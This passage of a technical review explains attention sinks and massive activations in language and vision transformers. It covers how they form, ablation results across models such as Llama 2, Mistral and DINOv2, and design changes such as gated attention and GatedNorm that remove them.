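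$$\text{sr}(U) = \frac{\|U\|_F^2}{\|U\|_2^2}$$

Stable rank is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries, divided by the largest part of that sum that lies along a single direction. It is 1 if two tokens both receive (3, 4), and 2 if one receives (3, 4) and the other (−4, 3). Stable rank doesn't depend on the matrix's overall scale, so the length of the sink's value vector is also needed to distinguish a broadcast from a no-op.

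To study the two mechanisms separately, they trained small transformers on sequences of 32 random vectors. The no-op task required the attention head to update some tokens and leave others unchanged. A special token at the start received 99.3% of the attention from tokens that required no update, and 1.2% from those that did. Its value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.9 for an ordinary token.

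In the broadcast task, the model had to pick out one token by its content and add a rotated copy of that token's vector to every position. Nearly all the attention went to the chosen token, and its value vector was about as long as those of the other tokens.

The researchers then altered the sinks and measured the mean squared error on each task. For the broadcast task, these are the results of changing the second of the model's two layers:

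| Change to the sink | No-op task | Broadcast task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Set its value vector to zero | 0.019 | 3.07 |
| Use the sink's value vector from another sequence | 0.019 | 1.95 |
| Use an ordinary token's value vector from another sequence | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| Remove all attention to it and rescale the rest | 0.14 | 2.27 |

In the no-op task, the sink is useful only as a place to put attention. Removing its small value vector makes no difference, but forcing the tokens to attend elsewhere does. In the broadcast task, the value vector itself matters. Replacing it with the sink's value vector from another sequence made the model add something close to that sequence's chosen vector. The error against the correct output for that chosen vector fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Substituting an ordinary token's value vector instead changed the output about as much, but the error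 against the same target was 2.12.

Each task requires one of the two mechanisms, so these results show only that transformers can learn both. Fesser and colleagues therefore looked for the mechanisms in vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. These models usually also have a token that collects a summary of the image. In the models the researchers examined, this summary token is the main sink in early layers, and ordinary patches are the main sinks in deeper ones.

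The sinks in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, fell into two groups. In the early and middle layers, many had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as a no-op requires. In deeper layers, others had value vectors of normal length, and the head outputs had a stable rank near one, as in a broadcast. An image model from OpenAI's CLIP family had both kinds of sink.

The researchers ran similar interventions on pretrained vision transformers and measured how much the final vectors of the patches changed. For the no-op sinks, the results matched those from the small model. Zeroing the value vector had little effect, while inserting an ordinary one or removing the attention had a much larger effect. For the broadcast sinks, zeroing the value vector or removing the attention changed the final vectors substantially.

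In the tested heads, unlike in the small broadcast model, most of what a broadcast sink sends is the same for every image. Replacing the sink's value vector with the one from another image, or with the head's average sink value, changed the output far less than replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector. The broadcast is therefore closer to a constant offset than to a summary of the picture, although later layers depend on it.

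### Register tokens

When image patches serve as sinks, attention maps become harder to interpret, because plain background can receive more attention than the objects in the picture. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues proposed fixing this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input. Registers have learned starting vectors and don't correspond to any part of the image, so the model can use them as sinks instead of the patches.

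Fesser and colleagues examined a version of DINOv2-G with four registers. The registers drew nearly all the attention that had gone to sinks among the patches and the summary token. Most of the new sinks had short value vectors, but a smaller group had value vectors of normal length and nearly rank-one outputs. The registers had moved both kinds of sink and removed neither. This makes sense, since a register is still a token in the sequence and softmax treats it like any other. (In models that the researchers trained themselves, a gate that lets heads scale down their own output removed the no-op sinks they had detected, but the number of broadcast sinks went up.)

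The heads in a model with registers may therefore still be idle or still add a shared vector, even if the model's attention map is cleaner. A researcher would have to examine the registers' value vectors to find out.

### Do sinks in language models broadcast anything?

In language models, the evidence so far mostly favours the no-op, since the first token's value vectors are usually short. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that sinks also have the shortest value vectors in diffusion language models, which write a text over several rounds of revision and let every token attend to every other. In these models the sink often moves from one token to another between rounds. This suggests that sinks don't have short value vectors only because the first token can't see the rest of the text and so has nothing to pass on.

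A short value vector can still have an effect, however. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, studied the first token in Llama 3.1 8B with a measure that takes direction into account as well as length:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

Here *o* is the output of the whole attention block at position *i*, and *v* is the value vector of token *j* after the head's output matrix. The contributions from all tokens and heads add up to one, and a token's contribution is negative when *v* points against *o*. Attention weight alone explained 8% of the variation in the first token's contribution and 45% for other tokens.

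The first token's value vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens. Its average cosine with them is about −0.2, while the cosine between two other tokens' value vectors is about +0.2. Even when a head attends mostly to the sink, its many small weights on other tokens add up to a vector in the direction that their value vectors share. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the sink's value vector points away from the others in order to cancel some of this sum.

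They tested this by shrinking the first token's value vector step by step in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank, so the vector was contributing to the model's performance. When they set the vector to zero, the outputs of nearly idle heads moved back towards the shared direction. They changed all these layers together, so the test doesn't show how much any single head depends on the sink's value vector.

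They also found that a head's output is often shortest when the sink gets less than all of the attention. If the sink's share is α, they approximate the length of the output as

$$\|o\| \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2\|v_1\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

where κ is the typical length of the other value vectors and γ is their average dot product with the sink's. Suppose the sink's value vector has length 0.3, κ is 1 and γ is −0.06. The output is then shortest, at 0.27, when the sink gets 88% of the attention. At 100% its length is 0.3. A sink with a value vector perpendicular to the others would also give a minimum below 100%, at about 92% in this example, so the minimum alone isn't evidence that the sink opposes the other tokens. The direct measurements of the cosine are better evidence for that.

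This correction seems to be another constant offset, with a smaller value vector than in the broadcast sinks of vision transformers. Yoo and colleagues let the sink tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni attend to later parts of the input, which are normally hidden from them. The head outputs at the sinks hardly changed, so these outputs also seem to depend little on the input. When the researchers rotated the head outputs of other tokens towards the sink's value vector, accuracy on three sets of questions rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points. This small improvement fits their view that the sink supplies a shared offset that the model can use.

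*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) provides the best candidate for a sink that broadcasts something about the text. The researchers studied sinks that appear later in the text in Phi-3 Medium, a text-only model from Microsoft. In one head, some tokens attended to one sink and some to another. Each group received its own shared component from its sink, and the two groups were still distinguishable many layers later. The researchers describe this as "tagging" the tokens. Later layers could use such a tag to identify which part of the text a token belongs to, information that a constant offset would not carry.

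They also constructed a two-layer transformer that uses tags to average only the numbers after a separator. The separator is a sink that adds a large value to one coordinate of every later token, and the second layer then attends only to tokens with that value. This proves that the mechanism can work, but not that Phi-3 uses it.

Their evidence from Phi-3 itself is mostly observational. They did compare three methods of removing half the model's weights, one of which preserves the structure that they think produces the sinks. On MMLU, the three compressed models did about equally well without solved examples, but the one that kept this structure outperformed the others as the number of examples grew. This is what we would expect if tags help the model keep the examples apart. But the methods also change many other things in the model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the tags.

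A more direct test would be to swap the value vectors of these later sinks between texts, as Fesser and colleagues did with images. None of these studies did this in a text-only language model, so it remains unclear whether sinks in such models broadcast anything specific to the text.

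## Why are a few enormous activations almost the same for every input, yet costly to delete?

An attention sink can work in every text only if its key and value vectors stay much the same whatever the token is. In many language models, a handful of enormous values in the residual stream, called massive activations, keep these vectors stable. In some models, deleting four of these values ruins the output, even though they hardly change from one text to the next and so carry almost no information about what the model is reading.

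### Where they sit

Sun, Chen and colleagues count an activation as massive if its size is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at the same depth of the model. In Llama 2 7B, whose token vectors have 4,096 dimensions, massive activations occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, whatever the text. Llama 2 13B has them in dimensions 2100 and 4743. In Llama 2 7B, they occur on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Mixtral 8x7B also has them on other punctuation and on a few words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

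In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear abruptly in the output of the second layer, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and disappear before the end of the 32 layers. Over 100 texts of 4,096 tokens, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. Both standard deviations are about 5.5% of the size of the average. A median-sized activation averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than the average itself. In the 13B model, the massive activations vary by only about 1%.

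Some other dimensions are moderately large on many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten of these in Llama 2 7B, and neither dimension 1415 nor 2533 was among them.

### Zero against mean

To find out whether the model uses these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They either set the values to zero or replaced them with their averages over the 100 texts. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five sets of questions:

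| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B, perplexity | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 13B, perplexity | Llama 2 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Three of the five question sets offer two answers per question and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would score about 40% on average. When at most four enormous activations per text were set to zero, both models did no better than guessing. As a control, the same number of median-sized activations were set to zero, and performance didn't drop.

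The two interventions together reveal what kind of quantity this is. Any activation *a* on a text *x* is the sum of its average μ and a deviation δ that depends on the text:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Setting the activation to its mean μ removes only the deviation δ and is harmless, while setting it to zero also removes μ and is disastrous. The model therefore depends on the constant μ but not on the deviation. Engineers often build such a constant into a network and call it a bias, the *b* in *Wx* + *b*. Llama 2 seems to have learned to produce a similar constant from the first token.

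Setting the massive activations to their mean values leaves them on the same tokens. The test therefore shows that the model works without any information in their exact size, but their position could still matter in a model like Llama 2 7B, where one pair appears on the first full stop or line break.

The constant also appears in the output of the attention heads. For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the researchers split the attention output in Llama 2 7B into the part that comes from the two tokens with massive activations and the part from all the other tokens. The first part was nearly identical at every position and looked much the same for other inputs.

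Vision transformers gave similar results. In an image model from the CLIP family, zeroing the two largest massive activations lowered accuracy considerably, but setting them to their means hardly changed it. The researchers also tested four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, the extra tokens that can serve as sinks. When they replaced every register's vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so these registers also supply constants rather than a summary of the image.

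### Deleting them is not always costly

The original experiment on language models covered only two, both from the Llama 2 family. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated it on many more. Here are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text, with the usual marker at the start of the input:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
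|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the massive activations to their means was harmless in all ten models. The effect of setting them to zero ranged from total collapse to no change, even within the Gemma 2 family. So the finding that massive activations are constant is fairly general, but whether a model depends on them varies. One model, OLMo 2 7B, had no massive activations.

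Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse, but they did notice a weak pattern. Zeroing tends to do more harm when the values rise steeply in the first few layers, stay level, and drop sharply at the end. In Falcon 2 11B, where zeroing did little harm, they grow in several steps. The experiment's design may partly explain this pattern, because it zeroes the values only where they first appear. If a model keeps adding to them, later layers may restore much of what was zeroed.

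Some models don't fit the usual description. In Falcon 7B and two Gemma 3 models, massive activations also occur on words such as "polished" and "cold". In several Gemma models, the activations keep growing from layer to layer, and in Gemma 3 they can exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold.

### How one block makes them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations to one or two early blocks. In Llama 2 7B, the source is the feed-forward block of the second layer. Each neuron in this kind of block multiplies two numbers, both of which it computes from the block's normalised input *h*:

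$$\text{neuron}(h) = \text{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)$$

The vectors *g* and *u* are learned weights. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If *g* and *u* point in nearly the same direction and SiLU changes little, the neuron's value is roughly proportional to the square of how far *h* extends in that direction. The block's output in a massive dimension *k* is then approximately

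$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where *s* is a direction of length one and λ sets the strength and sign for each dimension. Doubling *s*·*h* makes the output four times as large. For most tokens *s*·*h* is close to zero, so the block adds almost nothing in these dimensions.

The massive dimensions share nearly the same *s*, which explains why they grow together and keep almost fixed ratios. In Llama 2 7B, both measured values vary by 5.5%, as expected if a single number determines them.

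Once the values are in the residual stream, they stay there, because the amounts that the middle blocks add to these dimensions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, the feed-forward block of layer 31 adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which cancels them before the model makes its prediction.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether massive activations are a side effect of using one stream for both intermediate work and the final answer. It used models of 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for the answer. The models still formed the same kind of outlier inside that channel, on the first token and in a fixed dimension. The paper takes this as evidence that the outlier has a function.

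The formula assumes that SiLU changes its input little, so it fits some models better than others. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on six models, and only Llama 2 7B roughly satisfied it. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the values before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of 0.23. Even without this assumption, the output grows with the square of an input dimension when that dimension is large enough, because SiLU then switches some neurons off and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

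Enormous activations can also form without squaring. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7B model with purely linear feed-forward blocks, its largest activation reached 688, compared with 3,818 in the standard design. In the linear model, it built up over several layers instead of one.

A few neurons produce most of the massive activations. In *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024), zeroing the input weights of the five neurons with the largest values in the relevant block of Llama 3 8B, about 0.0005% of the model, raised average perplexity from 8.2 to 123 and lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 39.4%. Zeroing the input weights of every other neuron in the block instead raised perplexity only to 21 and left accuracy at 71.0%. Producing the massive activations therefore matters more than everything else this block does. The other neurons may still be useful, since the model's 31 other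 layers may partly compensate for losing them.

### Why the token looks the same in every text

The next attention block reads the first token only after RMSNorm has divided its vector by the root mean square of all its entries. In Llama 2 7B, the two massive activations determine this divisor almost entirely:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2}{4096}} \approx 46.4$$

The massive activations become 2,557/46.4 ≈ 55 and −1,507/46.4 ≈ −32, and a typical entry of 0.2 becomes about 0.004. The vector still holds any information it had about the token's meaning, but in entries thousands of times smaller than the two massive activations.

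Normalisation removes most of the remaining variation. If both massive activations are 5.5% larger in another text, the divisor is 5.5% larger too, so the normalised values are still 55 and −32. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens with massive activations are quite different before the early block acts but point in nearly the same direction afterwards.

A head computes its key by multiplying the normalised vector by a matrix. Because the vector has only two sizeable entries, the key is approximately 55 times one row of that matrix minus 32 times another, so it is nearly the same in every text. A head can learn queries that match this key and use the token as a sink. The value vector is nearly constant for the same reason.

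This calculation leaves out the learned gains, which rescale each dimension after the division. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the first token's vector with the gains included, just before the attention block of the third layer in Llama 2 7B. The largest entry was only 1.26, but that was still about 260 times the average of 0.0048.

The same arithmetic may also explain why zeroing the two massive activations can be so destructive. Without them, the divisor becomes much smaller, so all the normalised entries that were close to zero grow. The new normalised vector is almost perpendicular to the old one. Every later head that relied on the sink then gets key and value vectors from it that are unlike the usual ones.

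Weaker interventions do less damage. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked dimensions of the first token's input to attention in Qwen3 4B, starting with those that have the largest gains. Masking 10% of the dimensions raised average accuracy on five tests slightly, from 64.4% to 64.9%. Masking all of them lowered it to 37.9%, but accuracy reached 62.2% when the researchers fine-tuned the model with the full mask in place. The model evidently depends on this input without fine-tuning, but it can learn to perform almost as well without the input.

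### Changing a single channel

Mao and colleagues looked for what triggers the amplifying block. In Llama 3.2 1B, they found that dimension 894 of the block's input is about 8.8 on the first token. In their example, every other dimension of that token was below 2 in absolute value, and dimension 894 was between −0.8 and 1.1 on the other tokens.

They then fed the block vectors of random numbers. The output had massive activations when they put the largest number in dimension 894, but not when they put it in dimension 0 or 1742. The block therefore responds to a large value in dimension 894 even when the rest of the input is meaningless.

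In a further test, they ran the whole model on ten ordinary sentences and overwrote dimension 894 on the first token only. They measured the sink score, the share of attention that the first token receives in the next layer, averaged over heads and positions. The score was normally 0.89. When they set the dimension to −7.5 or lower, it fell to about 0.46 and the massive activations disappeared.

This is good causal evidence that the massive activations help create the sink, but removing the unusual value was not enough. The score stayed near 0.89 for every setting down to −2.5, including zero, so the researchers had to push the value far in the other direction. Other parts of the input must also help trigger the block.

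The first token would get a fair amount of attention even without a sink, because the earliest tokens have few others to attend to. In a ten-token sentence with perfectly even attention, its score would be 0.29, so a score of 0.46 doesn't mean that half the sink survived.

### How the first token stands out

The amplifying block processes each token separately, so it can identify the first token only from information computed earlier. In Llama models, this information comes from attention, because the first token can attend only to itself, while every later token receives a mixture of value vectors.

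*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces how massive activations arise in Llama 2 7B. In the first layer's attention heads, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so tokens mostly attend to other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, which gives it an unusual output. A single neuron in that layer's feed-forward block uses this difference to separate first tokens from other tokens. In the second layer, neurons 7890 and 10411 respond to that neuron's signal and write the massive activations. When the researchers zeroed the neurons they had identified, the first token's vector became much shorter.

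Other researchers found the same neurons using different methods. Li and colleagues identified neuron 7890 by its exceptionally large weights, and Mao and colleagues found both neurons by combining the block's weights with its measured inputs and outputs. In a DeepSeek model built on Llama, Mao and colleagues also found neurons 198 and 2427, the same two that Yona and colleagues had found in Llama 3 8B, so these neurons seem to have kept their role through further training.

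Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special*, give a simple model of why mixing matters. Suppose that all value vectors have length one and a cosine of α with some shared direction, and are otherwise random. If a token gives attention *p* to each token it can see, the expected squared length of its output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first token, the sum is 1, so the length is 1. With α = 0.5 and even attention over 64 tokens, the length is about 0.51, because the random parts mostly cancel. Peng and colleagues measured a smaller drop in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at the 65th.

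Li and colleagues tested the idea by intervening on a token in the middle of the text. When they prevented it from attending to earlier tokens, it became a sink. They could also produce a sink without changing the attention pattern, by enlarging the difference between the token's attention output and the average output. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor didn't work, so the block doesn't respond to the output's length alone.

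These accounts differ on what marks the first token. Li and colleagues found that its attention output varies more from text to text than the outputs of later tokens. Peng and colleagues describe its direction as more stable, but their own formula implies the opposite. In the example above, the first token's output has a cosine of 0.5 with the shared direction, while the mixed output has a cosine of about 0.98. Li and colleagues' description therefore fits both the mathematics and the interventions better. Both groups agree that the first token's direction becomes nearly constant after the feed-forward block.

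Shi and colleagues agree that massive activations begin in a single feed-forward block, in layer 7 of Qwen3 4B, and show that the gains of the normalisation step just before it contribute. They attribute sinks to the first token's fixed direction rather than to softmax. Li and colleagues attribute that direction, in turn, to the averaging that softmax imposes. The two explanations are compatible if softmax determines which token stands out and the later block fixes its direction.

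Full stops and line breaks can trigger the same block. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so their outputs resemble those of the first token.

Mistral 7B apparently identifies the first token by recognising the special marker that normally opens the text, rather than by its position. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 88% to 2% in Mistral 7B from the third layer on, but stayed at 95% in Llama 3.1 8B. Oh and colleagues also found that Mistral's massive activations were on the marker when it was present and on the first full stop when it was absent.

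### What happens when a word repeats

Detecting the first token by its lack of mixing can fail when a word is repeated, because a mixture of identical vectors is the same as a single one. Llama encodes position only in queries and keys, so copies of a word have identical value vectors in the first layer. A head that attends only to these copies outputs that same value vector, however it divides its attention among them. Any earlier text gets a smaller share of the attention as the run of copies gets longer. Yona and colleagues proved that the last copy's vector approaches the one the word would have as the first token.

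In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word many times, it eventually produced unrelated text, some of it memorised from its training data. Yona and colleagues explained this by finding that after enough repetitions, the neurons that amplify the first token also respond to the copies. Many tokens then look like sinks and draw heavy attention. This took about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

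Two different words can have the same effect as an exact repetition. In Llama 2, different heads in the first layer handle different groups of words, and two words from the same group can be enough to cause an error in that group's head. In the input "Sch Com", for example, both tokens got unusually long vectors.

The researchers could prevent the failure in Llama 2 by editing neuron 7890. They left its value on the first token unchanged and replaced its value on every later token with its value on the second. Accuracy on five standard tests changed by −0.2 to +1.0 percentage points. A similar edit to Mistral 7B lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points. In Llama 2, then, the neuron's response after the second token contributes little to accuracy on these tests, although zeroing massive activations ruins the model.

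The explanation is still incomplete. Repeating certain words, such as "dust", doesn't create sinks in Llama 2, and Yona and colleagues did not see Llama 2's way of marking the first token in any other model. They also don't know why the extra sinks lead a model to reproduce its training data.

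## Does a transformer need sinks and massive activations?

Deleting the massive activations of Llama 2 7B ruins the model, but this shows only that a model trained with them depends on them. A model with a different design might never form them. Researchers have studied this by proving what softmax attention can compute, and by training models without the design features that produce sinks and massive activations. Their results suggest that a transformer needs some way to switch attention heads off, and probably some way to adjust the scale of its activations. Sinks and massive activations are one way to do this, and other designs work at least as well.

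### A task that forces a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studied a task in which an attention head must act at one token and do nothing at the others. The input is a sequence of vectors that begins with a fixed start marker. One later vector, at a random position, is the trigger, and the rest are ordinary. Every vector except the marker contains random numbers as its content and a flag for its type. At the trigger, the head must output the average of all the vectors so far, including the trigger but not the marker. Everywhere else it must output zero.

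The theorem covers every model with a single softmax attention layer. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that if the model's worst error is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\alpha_{i,1} \ge 1-\epsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i$$

where α with subscripts *i*,1 is the attention that position *i* gives to the marker. A nearly perfect model must therefore have a nearly perfect sink.

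To see why, suppose an ordinary token *z* in second position gives itself 20% of its attention. The output there must be within η of zero. The marker's value vector has length at most η, because the marker can attend only to itself and must also output zero. So *z*'s contribution has length at most 2η, and its value vector has length at most 2η/0.2 = 10η. Now put a trigger in third position, right after *z*. The output there must contain half of *z*, but *z* can add at most 10η to it. The trigger's own value vector can't supply the rest, because it points in the same direction whatever *z* is.

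In a longer sequence, the value vectors of several tokens might cancel out, making the attention output zero without a sink. The proof rules this out by considering shorter sequences first. Adding a token to a sequence can only lower the softmax weights of the other tokens, so a contribution that has to be small in a short sequence is also small in a longer one.

Ran-Milo also proved that the task doesn't require a sink if the head uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. Such a head can give every token a weight of zero. In experiments with 16-token sequences, trained softmax models put nearly all their attention on the marker at non-trigger positions, while ReLU models put almost none on it and solved the task about as well.

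### How far the proof reaches

The proof extends to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant and in which adding a token never raises another token's weight. It doesn't apply to a head with a gate that can scale its output down to zero.

The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for models with several layers. It guarantees a strong sink in at least one layer, at one or more non-trigger positions, and only for models without feed-forward blocks. When Ran-Milo trained a four-layer softmax model with four heads per layer, one head gave the marker almost no attention. The theorem therefore can't explain why so many heads in large language models have sinks.

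Súkeník and colleagues question the proof's assumption that any two tokens likely to appear somewhere in a sequence are also likely to appear in second and third position. They prove a more general result without it. A head could in principle output zero by averaging value vectors that cancel, or by letting a token with a zero value vector attend to itself. Under some geometric conditions, which they found to hold in trained models, neither method works if a later token may need to copy the content of those same tokens. The result applies only when the head must output exactly zero. If it only has to avoid moving information between tokens, each token can attend to itself instead.

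Softmax isn't the only part of the design that matters. *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (2026) points out that a sink is useful because the attention block adds its whole output to the residual stream. If the addition must be shorter than δ, the sink's share of attention has a lower limit:

$$\alpha_1 \ge 1-\frac{\delta+\epsilon}{c\,\mu}$$

Here ε is the greatest length of the sink's value vector, μ is the least length of the others, and *c* is the fraction of that length that remains when the others are averaged. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and μ = 1, the sink must get at least 85% of the attention if none of the other vectors' length cancels, and at least 70% if half does. If nine-tenths cancels, no sink is needed by this formula. A block that could shrink its output before adding it wouldn't need one either.

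### A dimension that is always on

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that outliers are useful because normalisation lets them rescale everything else. Its main new evidence concerns residual sinks, fixed dimensions of the residual stream that have unusually large values on most tokens. Massive activations occur on only a few tokens, so residual sinks are a clearer example of a frequently active component. The same dimension can show both patterns. In Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also large on most others.

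Consider a vector of 4,096 entries, in which one entry is 1,000 and the rest are 1. RMSNorm divides it by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1000^2+4095}{4096}} \approx 15.7$$

so the ordinary entries shrink from 1 to about 0.064. If the outlier were 500, they would shrink only to 0.127. By changing one number, the network can turn thousands of others up or down.

The outlier itself becomes about 64, but the learned gain then shrinks it. In one Qwen model with a residual sink in dimension 304, the gain for that dimension fell as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1. A gain of 0.004 reduces the 64 to about 0.26. The dimension therefore has almost no direct effect on the next block and acts mainly through the divisor. Similarly, an attention sink has a short value vector and acts mainly through the softmax denominator.

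Qiu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size of the normalised vector, measured by its root mean square:

$$\text{size} \le g_{max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2 r^2}$$

where *g*ₘₐₓ is the largest gain, *r* is the outlier's size divided by the length of the whole vector, and ε is the outlier's gain as a fraction of the largest. In the example, *r*² is 0.996, so the bound is about 0.064 when the largest gain is 1.

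Small gains could rescale every token by the same factor without an outlier. But an outlier also preserves differences in size that RMSNorm normally removes. For example, RMSNorm gives the same output for a vector of ones and a vector of twos. If both also contain an entry of 1,000, their ordinary entries come out at about 0.064 and 0.127, so the second is still about twice the first. This follows from the formula, but it doesn't show that trained models use outliers for this purpose. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why training needs rescaling.

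### Training with outliers held down

To test whether outliers are useful, the Qwen researchers trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. In some runs they clipped the residual stream, replacing any value above a limit with the limit itself. In others they replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, a function that squashes each entry separately, so no entry can rescale the others. They also tried gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by numbers the model computes from the current token's vector.

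| Design | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clipped at 100 or at 10 | – | Training diverged |
| Dynamic Tanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |

Clipping at 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006, or about 0.6% in perplexity. Dynamic Tanh raised it by 0.252, or about 29% in perplexity. (The paper gives 0.259, which is the difference between Dynamic Tanh and the gated model.) Gated attention lowered the loss slightly and cut the largest activation by more than half.

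Clipping with a limit of 10 made the standard model's training diverge but worsened the gated model's result by only 0.003. Most of the harm from clipping therefore seems to come from disrupting attention sinks and massive activations, which gating makes largely unnecessary. The sinks that remain in a gated model appear to help a little.

Two further changes targeted these residual sinks. The first, PreAffine, multiplies each dimension by a learned number just before RMSNorm. The model can then keep a moderate value in the residual stream and enlarge it only for the normalisation. Adding PreAffine to the gated model reduced its largest activation from 2,800 to 640 and its loss by 0.003. In a larger model, the outlier had moved from the activations into the weights, where one of the learned multipliers reached 7.19 while the gain that followed it was only 0.06.

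The second change, GatedNorm, puts a small gate after each normalisation step, so the model can rescale its activations directly. The largest activation fell to 430 and the loss to 1.951. In the larger model, no gain was further from 1 than 0.73, so the model no longer had a dimension that it enlarged before normalisation and suppressed afterwards. GatedNorm also made this model easier to compress. Rounding its weights and activations to four bits lowered its average benchmark score by 1.23 points, compared with 2.76 for PreAffine.

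Comparisons of feed-forward blocks give some indirect support to the rescaling account. Most current models use a block called SwiGLU, whose neuron activations can grow very large. Replacing it with GLU, a version with a bounded gate, made the outliers smaller but raised the loss by 0.011. With gated attention and GatedNorm, GLU had a slightly lower loss than SwiGLU (1.948 against 1.951). SwiGLU's usual advantage may therefore come partly from how easily it produces outliers.

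### Removing one and keeping the other

Sun, Canziani and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that models can perform just as well without sinks or massive activations. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink column shows the share of heads with a sink, using Gu and colleagues' measure.

| Design or training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
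|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm at the end of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gated attention, one gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The extra RMSNorm limits how much each block can add to the residual stream. It reduced the largest activation by 86% but left nearly as many sinks. Massive activations help create sinks in ordinary models, but a model can evidently learn another way to make the first token's key stand out.

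The last row shows the reverse. When training used texts as long as before but left predictions near the start out of the loss, most sinks disappeared, yet the largest activation became ten times larger. Sinks and massive activations therefore don't have to rise and fall together, even though they usually occur on the same tokens.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction. This fits poorly with the over-mixing account, in which longer texts should make sinks more useful. Barbero and colleagues found more sinks in models trained on longer texts, but they didn't exclude early positions from the loss, and their models were much smaller. Neither account seems to explain both results.

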